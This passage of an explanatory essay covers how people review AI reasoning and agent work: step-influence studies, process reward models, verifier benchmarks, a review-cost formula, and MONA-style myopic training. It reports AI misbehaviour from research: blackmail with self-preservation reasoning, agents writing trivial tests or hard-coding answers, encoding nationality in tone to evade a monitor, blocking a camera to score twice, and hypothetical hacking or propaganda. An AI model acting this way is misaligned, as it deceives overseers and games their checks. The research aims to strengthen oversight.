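Three years later, Luo and colleagues tested factored decomposition again on three newer open models, using 100 questions designed to bring out social biases. For each fact in a question, they measured how much changing it affected the answer and how often the explanation cited it as an influence, and correlated the two. Factored decomposition raised the correlation for all three models, for example from 0.73 to 0.78 for Qwen3.5-27B, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The method did not reduce the number of influences that Qwen3.5-27B's explanations left out.

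Luo and colleagues had more success by removing context from the whole question. They removed every fact that the model's first explanation didn't cite, then asked the shortened question in a fresh context. This cut the number of hidden influences in Qwen3.5-27B from 12 to 6. The number didn't fall for Qwen3.5-9B, because its explanations cited different facts each time it answered. The method also can't help when an explanation cites a fact that had no effect.

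Asking for finer steps without hiding anything has done less to make the answer depend on the steps. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether 100 short texts were positive or negative. When asked to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote about 18 steps instead of 12, but the share of steps that the answer depended on hardly changed, from 14.1% to 15.4%. Telling it to go through the indicators of sentiment one by one raised the share from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

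### Which sentences are worth reading

If many steps do little, a reviewer needs to know which ones do a lot. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure a sentence's influence by making the model write it again. They keep everything before the sentence, have the model continue from there many times, and select the runs in which the new sentence means something different. They then compare the final answers in those runs with the answers the model gives when the original sentence stays. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, write this as

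$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\ \|\ p(A_S)\,\big]$$

where $A_S$ stands for the answers with sentence $S$ in place, $A'$ for the answers after the model replaces it, and $T \not\approx S$ for the condition that the replacement $T$ differs in meaning. $D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they match.

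Bogdan and colleagues examined a model's chain of reasoning on a problem that asks how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. Each base-16 digit takes four bits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the answer is 19. From the sixth sentence to the twelfth, the model leaned increasingly towards 20, and its chance of being right declined steadily. In the thirteenth, it switched to converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of being right jumped. A test that forces an immediate answer misses the importance of this sentence, because the sentence helps by starting a calculation. Across the problems they studied, the most influential sentences were generally those in which the model planned, expressed doubt or backtracked, although calculations were the most common type.

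Influence is very unevenly spread across steps. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) resampled from every step of a small model's maths solutions. Only about 2% of the steps changed the chance of reaching the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Those steps can be hard to recognise. In one geometry solution, the model wrote twice, in very similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first instance had no effect, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues also trained other models to find influential steps from the text alone. Of the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest, 55–60% were actually influential in solutions with wrong answers, but only 8–16% were in solutions with correct answers.

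The most alarming sentence in a model's reasoning may not be the one that most affects what the model does. Macar and colleagues studied a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that the model's survival came first, had almost no effect on whether the model went through with the blackmail, while sentences in which it planned the blackmail had more. A reviewer would still want to see the sentences about self-preservation, since they are evidence of trouble even if they didn't cause it.

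Macar and colleagues also found that sentences the model could plausibly have written itself changed its decisions much more than handwritten ones inserted at the same points. Models often ignored or overrode text that didn't fit. Tests that edit a chain by hand may therefore understate how much the chain matters.

Sometimes a wrong answer can't be traced to a single sentence in the chain of thought. Macar and colleagues took 40 chains in which a model had adopted a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it. They pasted longer and longer portions of each chain into a prompt that didn't contain the suggestion. The model became more likely to give the wrong answer as the portion grew, and the increase was usually gradual. With the suggestion present, models wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so part of its effect was to remove second thoughts, and a reader would have no reason to notice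 their absence.

A step with low influence may still need checking. Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically essential and still score zero for influence, if the model would have reached the same answer from any point. For example, if the migration agent would fill in the billing country however it phrased its reasoning, the sentence where it states this has no measurable influence. But that is the sentence an engineer who knows about customers abroad would want to correct.

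Resampling also takes too much computation for routine use. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* puts it at hundreds of runs per prompt and proposes predicting a sentence's influence from the model's internal numbers instead. Without such a tool, an engineer who has time for thirty sentences of the night's log should read the plan, the places where the agent changed its mind and the reasoning just before any command that can't be undone. Those sentences are better choices than every hundredth one, even though they are no longer than the rest.

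## How step size affects the accuracy and cost of checking

An engineer who has found the right part of the migration agent's log still has to decide whether the agent's work is correct. Suppose the agent ran a command that deletes every customer record whose email address also appears in an older record. To judge this step, the engineer needs to know its inputs (whether the agent had already combined the orders from both records), its purpose (whether it is meant to remove duplicate accounts or tidy a mailing list) and the standard it must meet (whether it may delete a few customers' records because couples share an email address).

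Smaller steps make mistakes easier to locate. If the finished database is wrong, any of three hundred commands could be at fault, but an engineer who checks each command knows which one failed. But this requires three hundred judgments, each of which takes much the same background knowledge as judging the whole script. Some commands, like the one that filled in Ireland for the Dublin branch, make sense only in context.

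### Two experiments with graded steps

Researchers have studied this mostly in maths, where final answers are easy to check. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using school-level problems. The researchers treated each line of a solution as a step. People saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first line with a major mistake, meaning one that was wrong or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Lines before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. One decision per solution therefore labelled every line, and 1,560 solutions yielded 9,856 labels.

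Researchers compared a model trained to imitate worked solutions with one trained only on whether its final answers were right. The two gave wrong answers about equally often, on 22.3% and 23.5% of problems. But 11.4% of the first model's correct answers came from solutions with a faulty step, compared with 19.8% of the second's. One solution included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer. The faulty-step rates are rough, because raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

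Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which learn to predict a grader's verdict. A process reward model predicts whether the steps so far are correct, and an outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer will be. When they used reward models to choose among 96 solutions, the share of right answers reached through a faulty step fell to 3.5% with the process model and 4.4% with the outcome model, a small difference. The outcome model's scores matched human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in fields other than maths, because a bad step there can help to produce a highly rated result. In early tests, choosing the best candidate after every step gave slightly worse answers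 than choosing among complete solutions.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind OpenAI's process supervision results, used harder problems and far more labels. A model based on GPT-4, trained to write one step per line, produced the solutions. People labelled a step positive if it was correct and easy to verify and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They stopped labelling each solution at its first negative step. The dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

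The system solved 78.2% of a set of 500 competition problems when a process reward model chose among many solutions. On recent science and maths exams, it got 72.9% right with the process reward model, 63.8% with an outcome reward model and 61.3% when the most common answer was chosen. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that varied only the type of label, using the large process reward model in place of human graders. Step labels gave better results at every quantity of data. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to more precise feedback, since a step label shows where a solution went wrong, while an outcome reward model has to infer it.

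Small steps can hide a lack of progress, as happened in an early phase of the labelling. People chose among several next steps, and the model continued from one they had approved. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, each reasonable, that barely moved towards an answer. For the remaining 95% of the labels, the model wrote complete solutions before anyone graded them.

The number of steps can also affect a solution's score. Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. If a reward model assigns every step a 98% probability of being correct, a ten-step solution scores 82%. If the same text is divided into twenty steps, each still at 98%, it scores 67%.

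### Deciding where a step ends

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1, and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model.

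Lightman and colleagues largely avoided these problems. Their model wrote one step per line, people supplied the labels, and they never used the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the two accounts are compatible. DeepSeek also found process reward models good at ranking finished answers, but in large-scale training the benefit was small relative to the extra computation. For maths and code, it rewarded answers that matched a known solution and programs that passed tests.

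Automatic labels are cheap, but they don't measure exactly whether a step is correct. A common method has a model finish the solution several times from a given step and marks the step as good if any attempt reaches the right answer. The step may still be wrong, because the model can sometimes correct a mistake later. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on automatically generated labels did very badly at locating errors, and that the best overall result came from a model with additional large-scale step labels.

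Defining a step is still a problem. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), most systems cut the text at line breaks or other fixed markers, and a reward model may penalise sound reasoning because it was cut at an awkward point. A model in training can exploit the cuts if it controls where they fall. In an experiment in *ScalePRM* (2025), 40% of the reward came from the average correctness of the steps, and models learned to raise that average by splitting simple operations into many trivial steps.

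Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, placed step boundaries where the model's output was least certain, at the 2% of tokens to which it had given the lowest probabilities. In maths solutions, only 2.7% of these boundaries fell on line breaks, and many fell in the middle of calculations. In computer code, 80% fell in comments, the notes programmers write for human readers, though comments made up only 19% of the text. Most of those comments set out a plan for the lines that followed.

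A reward model trained on these steps chose the right answer to 90.45% of school-level problems from 64 candidates, compared with 88.70% for an earlier reward model that used line breaks. Preparing its training data also cost less than 70% as much as for the two earlier models in the comparison. But the models were trained on different solutions, so the step boundaries may not explain the gain. When Liu and colleagues had their model score each solution at five random points instead, it still got 90.22%. A second version did better when scoring at random points than at its own boundaries. The exact position of the scoring points seems to matter little for ranking finished solutions.

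### How well checkers find the faulty step

A reviewer who needs to correct the work, and not just rank it, has to find the mistake. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this, built from 3,400 maths solutions. The checker has to name the first faulty step or report that there is none. Some of the models that wrote the solutions broke them into fragments, while others put several ideas into one long paragraph. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed the line breaks and had another model divide the text again.

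Zheng and colleagues found that a right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning as problems get harder. On school-level problems, 3.5% of solutions with the right answer contained a faulty step, compared with 51.8% on the hardest set. Graders with doctoral-level training in maths hesitated over problems they didn't know how to solve, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Even then, the first three graders all agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty solutions in the hardest set. The researchers discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three of up to five graders agreed.

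Uesato and colleagues had seen something similar in how well their raters agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.92 on where the first mistake occurred in the training examples, which included many wrong answers. It was only 0.34 on whether solutions with the right answer were sound throughout. Wrong answers often contain an obvious mistake, while faults behind a right answer can be subtle. Step-by-step checking is therefore least reliable in some of the cases where reviewers need it most, those where checking only the answer would find nothing wrong.

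*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs and other olympiad-level problems, with solutions written by leading models of the time. Preparing the test's 1,860 steps took over 500 hours of human work, including several rounds of review, or about 16 minutes per step. A step counted as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or lacked enough justification.

Each score in the table is the average of how often the checker accepted correct work and how often it caught faulty work. When the task was to find the first error, the checker had to name the right step for this to count as a catch. A checker that accepted everything would score 50% in every column.

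| Checker | Judging each step | Judging the whole solution | Naming the first error directly | Finding the first error by judging every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% | 66.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1% | 83.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 58.9% | 52.4% | 52.0% |

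Most models located the first error more reliably when they had to give a verdict on every step, perhaps because this made them check each one more closely. The gain was largest for capable models, while some weaker ones got worse on a measure that penalises accepting nearly everything.

Weak checkers fail mainly by accepting faulty steps. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the faulty ones. Another model approved a step that claimed a general rule after proving it for a single value. A company that put such a checker at every step would still miss most of the faulty steps.

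Pandit and colleagues found that letting gpt-oss-120B reason for longer about each solution raised its score on the stricter measure from 61.5 to 74.6, but taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. They also found that models were generally better at checking their own solutions than at writing correct ones, so a checker may not have to be as capable as the model it checks.

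Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. But *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) still describes errors as hard to locate, even for strong checkers. Outside maths, *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested whether models can judge the individual steps of agents that use tools, and even the strongest models were also too ready to call a step good.

### Checking less often

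A designer can keep the steps the same size and check only every second or third one. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this by having one model write maths solutions and another score the unfinished drafts. At each check, the system kept only the best drafts. The number of paragraphs between checks, $g$, could range from one to the length of the whole solution.

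The best interval depended on the writing model. A strong maths model did best with a check every three paragraphs, where its peak accuracy was about 4 percentage points higher than with a check at every paragraph. With the longer interval, it reached 88% accuracy using about a quarter of the computation it needed to reach 87.5% with a check at every paragraph. A weaker general-purpose model did best with a check at every paragraph. A third model, of middling ability, did best with a check every two paragraphs, and checks every four paragraphs were too infrequent.

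Checking every paragraph was often redundant, because in over half of cases the checker's score changed by less than 1% of its range across two paragraphs. Chen and colleagues suggest that checking an unfinished thought can also add noise, leading the system to discard a good draft. At larger budgets, a bigger checker run every two paragraphs did better than a smaller one run every paragraph.

A middle size also did best in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly by penalising chunks of text that contribute little. Accuracy on one maths benchmark rose from 83.6% with 150-token chunks to 86.5% with 350-token chunks. On a harder benchmark, accuracy fell from 34.0% with 350-token chunks to 29.0% with 650-token chunks.

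The theory in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) implies that checks should become finer as the budget grows or the problems get harder. Chen and colleagues instead found that sparser checks worked better with larger budgets and on their harder set of problems. One likely reason for the difference is that the theory assumes finer checks are always more accurate, which isn't true if the checker is given an incomplete thought.

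### A simple model of review cost

The cost of human review can be put into a simple formula. The version here is an illustration with invented numbers, and its purpose is to show which facts matter. Let $m$ be the size of a step, and suppose one review costs

$$a + b\,m^{\gamma}$$

Here $a$ is the fixed cost of learning the step's inputs, purpose and standard before the review can start. The second term is the cost of examining the work itself, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly that cost rises as the step gets larger. Dividing by $m$ gives the cost per unit of work:

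$$c(m) = \frac{a}{m} + b\,m^{\gamma-1}$$

Larger steps spread the fixed cost over more work. If $\gamma$ is greater than 1, they also make each unit of work more expensive to examine. The cheapest size is where these effects balance. Setting the derivative of $c(m)$ to zero gives

$$m^{\gamma} = \frac{a}{b(\gamma-1)}$$

Suppose an engineer is reviewing the migration script and one unit is 50 lines. With $a = 5$ minutes, $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, the step size that minimizes total checking time is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2 units (roughly 110 lines).

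| Size of each step | Review time per 50 lines |
|---|---|
| 50 lines | 6 minutes |
| About 110 lines | 4.5 minutes |
| 250 lines | 6 minutes |
| 500 lines | 10.5 minutes |

The best step size depends heavily on $a$, the fixed time needed to check each step. If a clear summary of the plan cut $a$ from 5 minutes to 1.25, the step size that minimizes checking time would halve. Better context for the reviewer can therefore make smaller steps practical.

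The value of $\gamma$ depends on the work. It is probably above 1 when the parts of a step affect one another, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Going from ten commands to twenty, for example, raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. If the parts are independent, $\gamma$ is close to 1, so checking two hundred postal addresses takes about twice as long as checking one hundred. It can be below 1 when the work is repetitive, since an engineer who has understood how the script converts one table can skim the next twenty.

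If $\gamma$ is 1, the cost per unit is $a/m + b$, which keeps falling as steps get larger. If $\gamma$ is below 1, both terms fall. Either way, reviewing the whole job at once costs least. Less frequent checking also lowers the cost in Chen and colleagues' formula, because it treats every call to the checker as costing the same. In their experiments, the reason to check more often was accuracy.

The formula so far counts only the reviewer's time. Reviewers also miss errors, and they may miss a larger share in a long step, where they have more to keep in mind. Suppose this adds an expected loss of $k\,m$ per unit of work. With $\gamma = 2$, the cheapest size becomes

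$$m = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b+k}}$$

The best size falls from 2.2 units to about 1.6 if $k = 1$, and to 1 if $k = 4$. Missed errors can also limit step size when $\gamma = 1$. The cost per unit is then $a/m + b + k\,m$, which is lowest at $m = \sqrt{a/k}$. An irreversible command, such as deleting the old tables, has a very high $k$, so it deserves its own review.

This holds only if reviewers miss a larger share of errors in larger steps. If they missed the same share at every size, the loss per unit would be constant and wouldn't affect the choice of step size. And if the purpose of very small steps is hard to see, as Lightman and colleagues found with runs of neutral steps, dividing the work further may cause reviewers to miss more errors.

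### Work a computer can check as a whole

When a program can check the work, both the effort of examining it and the risk of missing errors almost disappear. A proof checker accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every inference follows from fixed rules. The steps it examines are extremely small, but nobody has to decide where they begin or judge them one at a time. A person can submit a proof of any length and have all of it checked.

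In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. No person could have reviewed that much activity as it happened, but establishing that the theorem is true didn't require such a review, because a computer could check the finished proof.

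People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. OpenAI's result shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A proof checker can confirm that this follows from the definitions, but a reader has to notice the outside force and decide whether the theorem answers the question they care about.

The verdict also doesn't show how the agents found the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is equally valid either way, so checking it can't settle the dispute. The checker would also have accepted the same proof if some of the agents had broken into other computers to get more processing power. To rule that out, someone would have to inspect what the agents did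 during those 88 hours.

Most work has no equivalent of a proof checker. Automatic tests can check the whole migration script at once, confirming that it copied every record and that the totals match. But they check only what someone thought to test. If nobody wrote a test for the billing department's software, the script can pass every test and still delete tables that the department needs.

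## How much optimization fits between checkpoints

A test suite that doesn't cover the billing department's software is a weak check on one migration script. It does more damage when a company uses it to choose among a thousand scripts, or to train the agent that writes them. Some scripts pass only because they do something the tests don't cover, such as skipping the records that are hardest to convert. The more scripts the company chooses from, the more likely it is to pick one of these.

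Optimization here means any process that favours some outputs over others according to a measure. Examples include reinforcement learning and search, in which a program generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. An output can score well because it is good or because the measure overrates it, and selection favours both. Suppose one plan in a thousand gets a perfect score by exploiting a flaw in the measure. A search over four plans has about a 0.4% chance of including such a plan, while a search over 1,575 plans has about a 79% chance.

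*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) cites experiments in which Gao and colleagues optimized language models against an imperfect reward model. As they optimized harder, the models' performance by a more trusted standard rose and then fell.

### Ten small choices or one large one

By a common measure, choosing the best of four drafts at each of ten steps involves about the same amount of optimization as choosing the best of 1,575 complete plans.

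The measure is the KL divergence, which Macar and colleagues also used to compare a model's answers with and without a given sentence. Here it compares how likely each output is with selection and without it. A process that always picks at random from the better half of a model's outputs makes each of those outputs twice as likely, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). For a process that draws $n$ outputs and keeps the best, the bound is

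$$D_{KL} \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula can be derived by ranking all the outputs a model might produce on a scale from 0 to 1, where $u$ is the share of outputs that score lower. Without selection, an output is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of $n$ lands below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. Selection therefore multiplies the likelihood of an output at $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives the formula.

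*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as the model draws more samples. The formula is nearly exact when the model is very unlikely to produce the same output twice, as with a long plan.

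Suppose the migration takes ten steps. The agent drafts four versions of each step, and a reviewer picks the best one before the agent goes on. Each choice contributes at most $\ln 4 - 3/4$, or about 0.64 nats, so the ten choices contribute at most about 6.4 nats. If the reviewer instead picks once from a set of complete plans, the agent has to write about 1,575 of them to reach the same maximum.

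Selection can favour steps that work together only when the reviewer chooses among whole plans. Suppose the agent can write weak tests at step three and a script that skips difficult records at step seven. Each has a 5% chance of appearing in any draft, so one plan in 400 contains both. Either one alone looks slightly worse to a reviewer than the alternatives, but together they earn a perfect test score, which no honest plan achieves. If the reviewer chooses among 1,575 plans by test score, there is a 98% chance that at least one plan contains both, and such a plan will be chosen. If the reviewer instead picks from four drafts at each step, weak tests get through only when all four drafts have them, which happens about six times in a million.

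Suppose the reviewer can't tell weak tests from thorough ones, or a script that skips records from one that doesn't. If the reviewer chooses the tests and the script separately, each flaw stays at 5%, and both still appear together in one plan in 400, as often as they did before review.

Choosing step by step also requires less drafting when the steps don't depend on each other. It takes 40 drafts of single steps, while 1,575 plans contain 15,750 steps. Beirami and colleagues note that selecting text block by block generally gives a similar balance between reward and divergence with about a tenth as many samples.

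A total in nats does not measure danger. Developers often penalise a model in training for moving too many nats from its starting point. Farquhar and colleagues object that this distance is not directly connected to how harmful or hard to supervise an action is.

### Training without credit for later rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning resembles choosing among whole plans, because a reward at the end of a job makes all the actions that led to it more likely. Grading every step doesn't change this if the agent is still trained to maximize the sum of the grades. Farquhar and colleagues write that the agent then learns a process that both looks good and achieves a high outcome reward.

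Their method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), cuts the training span to one step. Where ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the expected value of $r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$, MONA looks for the action at step $i$ that maximizes

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the job. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how the action turns out.

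A MONA agent can still learn to prepare for the future. If the overseer approves of backing up the old database before changing it, training reinforces backups, even though their benefit comes much later. But the agent gets its foresight from the overseer's predictions, so training reinforces only preparations that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to influence only the current situation and reward, which includes the overseer's approval.

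"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each, both methods receive the same feedback and differ only in whether later rewards count towards earlier actions.

The first was the test-writing task described at the start. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote up to ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed language model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but it wasn't told to consider how much of the problem the tests covered. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), an interview with one of MONA's developers, gives the example of a program that should count certain items in a list. The agent tests only the empty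 list and then writes a program that always returns zero. The MONA agent earned less training reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

Filan asked why MONA didn't produce trivial tests too, since they are correct and the easiest to write. Lindner thought the grader probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, despite its instructions, and said the team had not tried a grader that scored only correctness. Similarly, the reviewer in the worked example above might find weak tests slightly worse or might be unable to tell. MONA removes the reward for setting up a later trick, but if the overseer is indifferent, the result depends on what the model tended to do before training.

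In the second environment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent rarely triggered the monitor but still scored almost perfectly, which should have been impossible without the nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English teacher with the same finances, it warned of very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score stayed at around 70%, the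 most it could get from cash flow alone.

Monitoring failed here even though the summary was in plain English and the monitor read all of it, so neither unread text nor a missing checkpoint explains the failure. The long training span gave the agent an incentive to put a code in text that looked harmless.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. Here the researchers could vary the training span. Agents with a span of one step did the job properly, while those with long spans learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents needed a somewhat longer span to do the job at all, but within a certain range of spans they still did it without blocking the camera.

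A longer span usually makes an agent more capable. As a counterexample, Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91 because the second step leads it away from the best path.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In one variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the result served as approval for the summary. Although the agent still trained on one step at a time, it learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to the tone.

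Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for the overseer to decide how much to approve of an action. At the safest end, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the job. This is very restrictive because it rules out plans the overseer could recognise as good but couldn't carry out. In their main experiments, the overseer instead predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues. The overseer could also consult experts or a prediction market, but traders might notice the coded nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the code without understanding it. At the other end, the overseer waits until the job is finished and uses the actual result, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

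Heath began to explore this range in Camera Dropbox. In data released with the original work, the ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two trained classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting exploitation, and rewarded the agent for the difference between their predictions. The best such agent never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

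That agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of its attempts achieved nothing. An agent that can't yet push a box into a hole is unlikely to have learned to block a camera first. It is therefore uncertain whether learned approval would stay safe if the agent trained long enough to be useful.

### Tricks that fit inside one step

MONA doesn't address exploitation within a single step. In the test-writing task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. This exploit needed no preparation in the earlier step, so training on one step at a time couldn't remove the incentive for it. The researchers discouraged it by penalising long programs. Flattery is another example, since a single reply can please a user by agreeing with a false belief.

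An agent can also use a single step to mislead the overseer about the future. Filan raises an objection from Richard Ngo, in which an AI system writes a book. A reviewer reads the first paragraph, imagines how the book will continue and approves the paragraph, without realising that the book will turn into propaganda for AI. The approval rewards the start of a harmful plan, even though training doesn't account for anything after that paragraph.

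Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent can use tricks within one step, but argue that these are easier to deal with. With a single action, the agent has fewer ways to undermine the evaluation and less time to move into situations people have never seen, where they may have only the reward signal to go on. If the designer chooses small steps, each one also has limited effects.

All three reasons depend on the step being small. Suppose a company trains the migration agent with a span of one step but defines a step as the complete job, from the first query to the new database. The agent can then write weak tests and exploit them within that step, and training rewards the combination. Dividing the job into twenty steps while keeping the span at one removes that reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat step size and span as closely related choices. They expect that keeping steps short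 enough may be a severe constraint for systems far more capable than people, but they don't know how severe.

### Thinking in isolation

The idea behind MONA is older than the paper. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, discussed it under the name process-based supervision, and credited it mainly to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It took a long exchange of comments for another AI safety researcher, Steve Byrnes, to work out what the proposal was. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, reconstructs it as follows:

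- The agent thinks for a limited time in isolation, with no access to the internet or to people. It may use a saved copy of the internet.
- It proposes an action in the outside world, such as an email to send or a command to run.
- For a small share of proposals, an auditor steps in before the action takes effect and judges how reasonable it looks, perhaps by comparing it with alternatives the agent could have proposed. The other proposals go ahead.
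- Training uses the auditor's verdict to adjust only what the agent did since its previous proposal.

Training never rewards an action for its real consequences, so it can't gradually reinforce harmful actions that happen to work. One of MONA's developers confirmed in a comment under Farquhar and colleagues' post that MONA is the same idea.

Byrnes and Karnofsky disagreed at first about whether isolation was essential. Byrnes, whose side of the exchange appears in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, imagined an agent with unmonitored internet access that is asked to design a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Before proposing its first step, the agent hacks into a website to read a paid textbook on cutting manufacturing costs. This improves the proposal, and the auditor, who sees only the proposal, rewards it. Karnofsky replied that developers could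 restrict the agent's tools when it generates alternatives for an audit and leave it unrestricted the rest of the time. Training would then not reinforce the hacking, but the agent would still have to be isolated during the part of its work that training adjusts.

This scheme puts no limit on hidden thinking, unlike the version that Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed. Byrnes suspected that people were using "step" to mean both any amount of processing that ends in something a person can inspect and an amount too small for dangerous planning to happen inside it. He argued that nobody can assume steps are too small for such planning unless there is a way to read the model's internal processing or the steps are as short as a language model's single tokens.

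Byrnes also worries that long isolated thinking could lead an agent to develop longer-term goals. If the auditor rewards good proposals, training reinforces whatever thinking produces them, including setting subgoals, inventing strategies and anticipating how the audit will go. The agent may also come to care about what happens after the next proposal, because predicting the future accurately helps it anticipate the auditor's opinion. Such an agent could behave well in every audit and then act on its longer-term goals when it had the chance. Shortening the thinking would remove this worry, but Byrnes doubts that an agent restricted this way could do much useful work.

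Karnofsky claims less for the proposal than Byrnes first assumed. He hopes there is a chance that the agent won't behave harmfully, even when it has the opportunity, if training never favours harmful behaviour over the alternatives. He thinks that, at worst, training would reinforce actions that look better to people than they are. Byrnes agrees that the proposal solves this narrow problem, but he thinks the larger problem of unintended goals remains. He also thinks the proposal could limit the agent's capability so much that it would achieve nothing significant.

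### What an auditor would have to know

Byrnes supports his claim about cost with three examples.

In one example, an AI system designing an aeroplane proposes to email its bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be exactly what the project needs, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell. The auditor has to be able to pick this question out of a thousand or a million that look just as sensible, because the agent is optimizing for the audit rather than the project. Byrnes thinks this could take so much context that the auditor would end up redoing most of the project.

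The size of this problem depends on the job. In the cost model given earlier, it is a high fixed cost $a$, which good summaries can lower. Karnofsky wants auditors to question the agent extensively about its reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the agent explain each action before the overseer judges it, but warn that explanations also give the agent more room to mislead the overseer within one step. They add that approval can take far longer in training than in live use, and might involve a whole research project. That helps only with the actions a developer has the resources to study this way.

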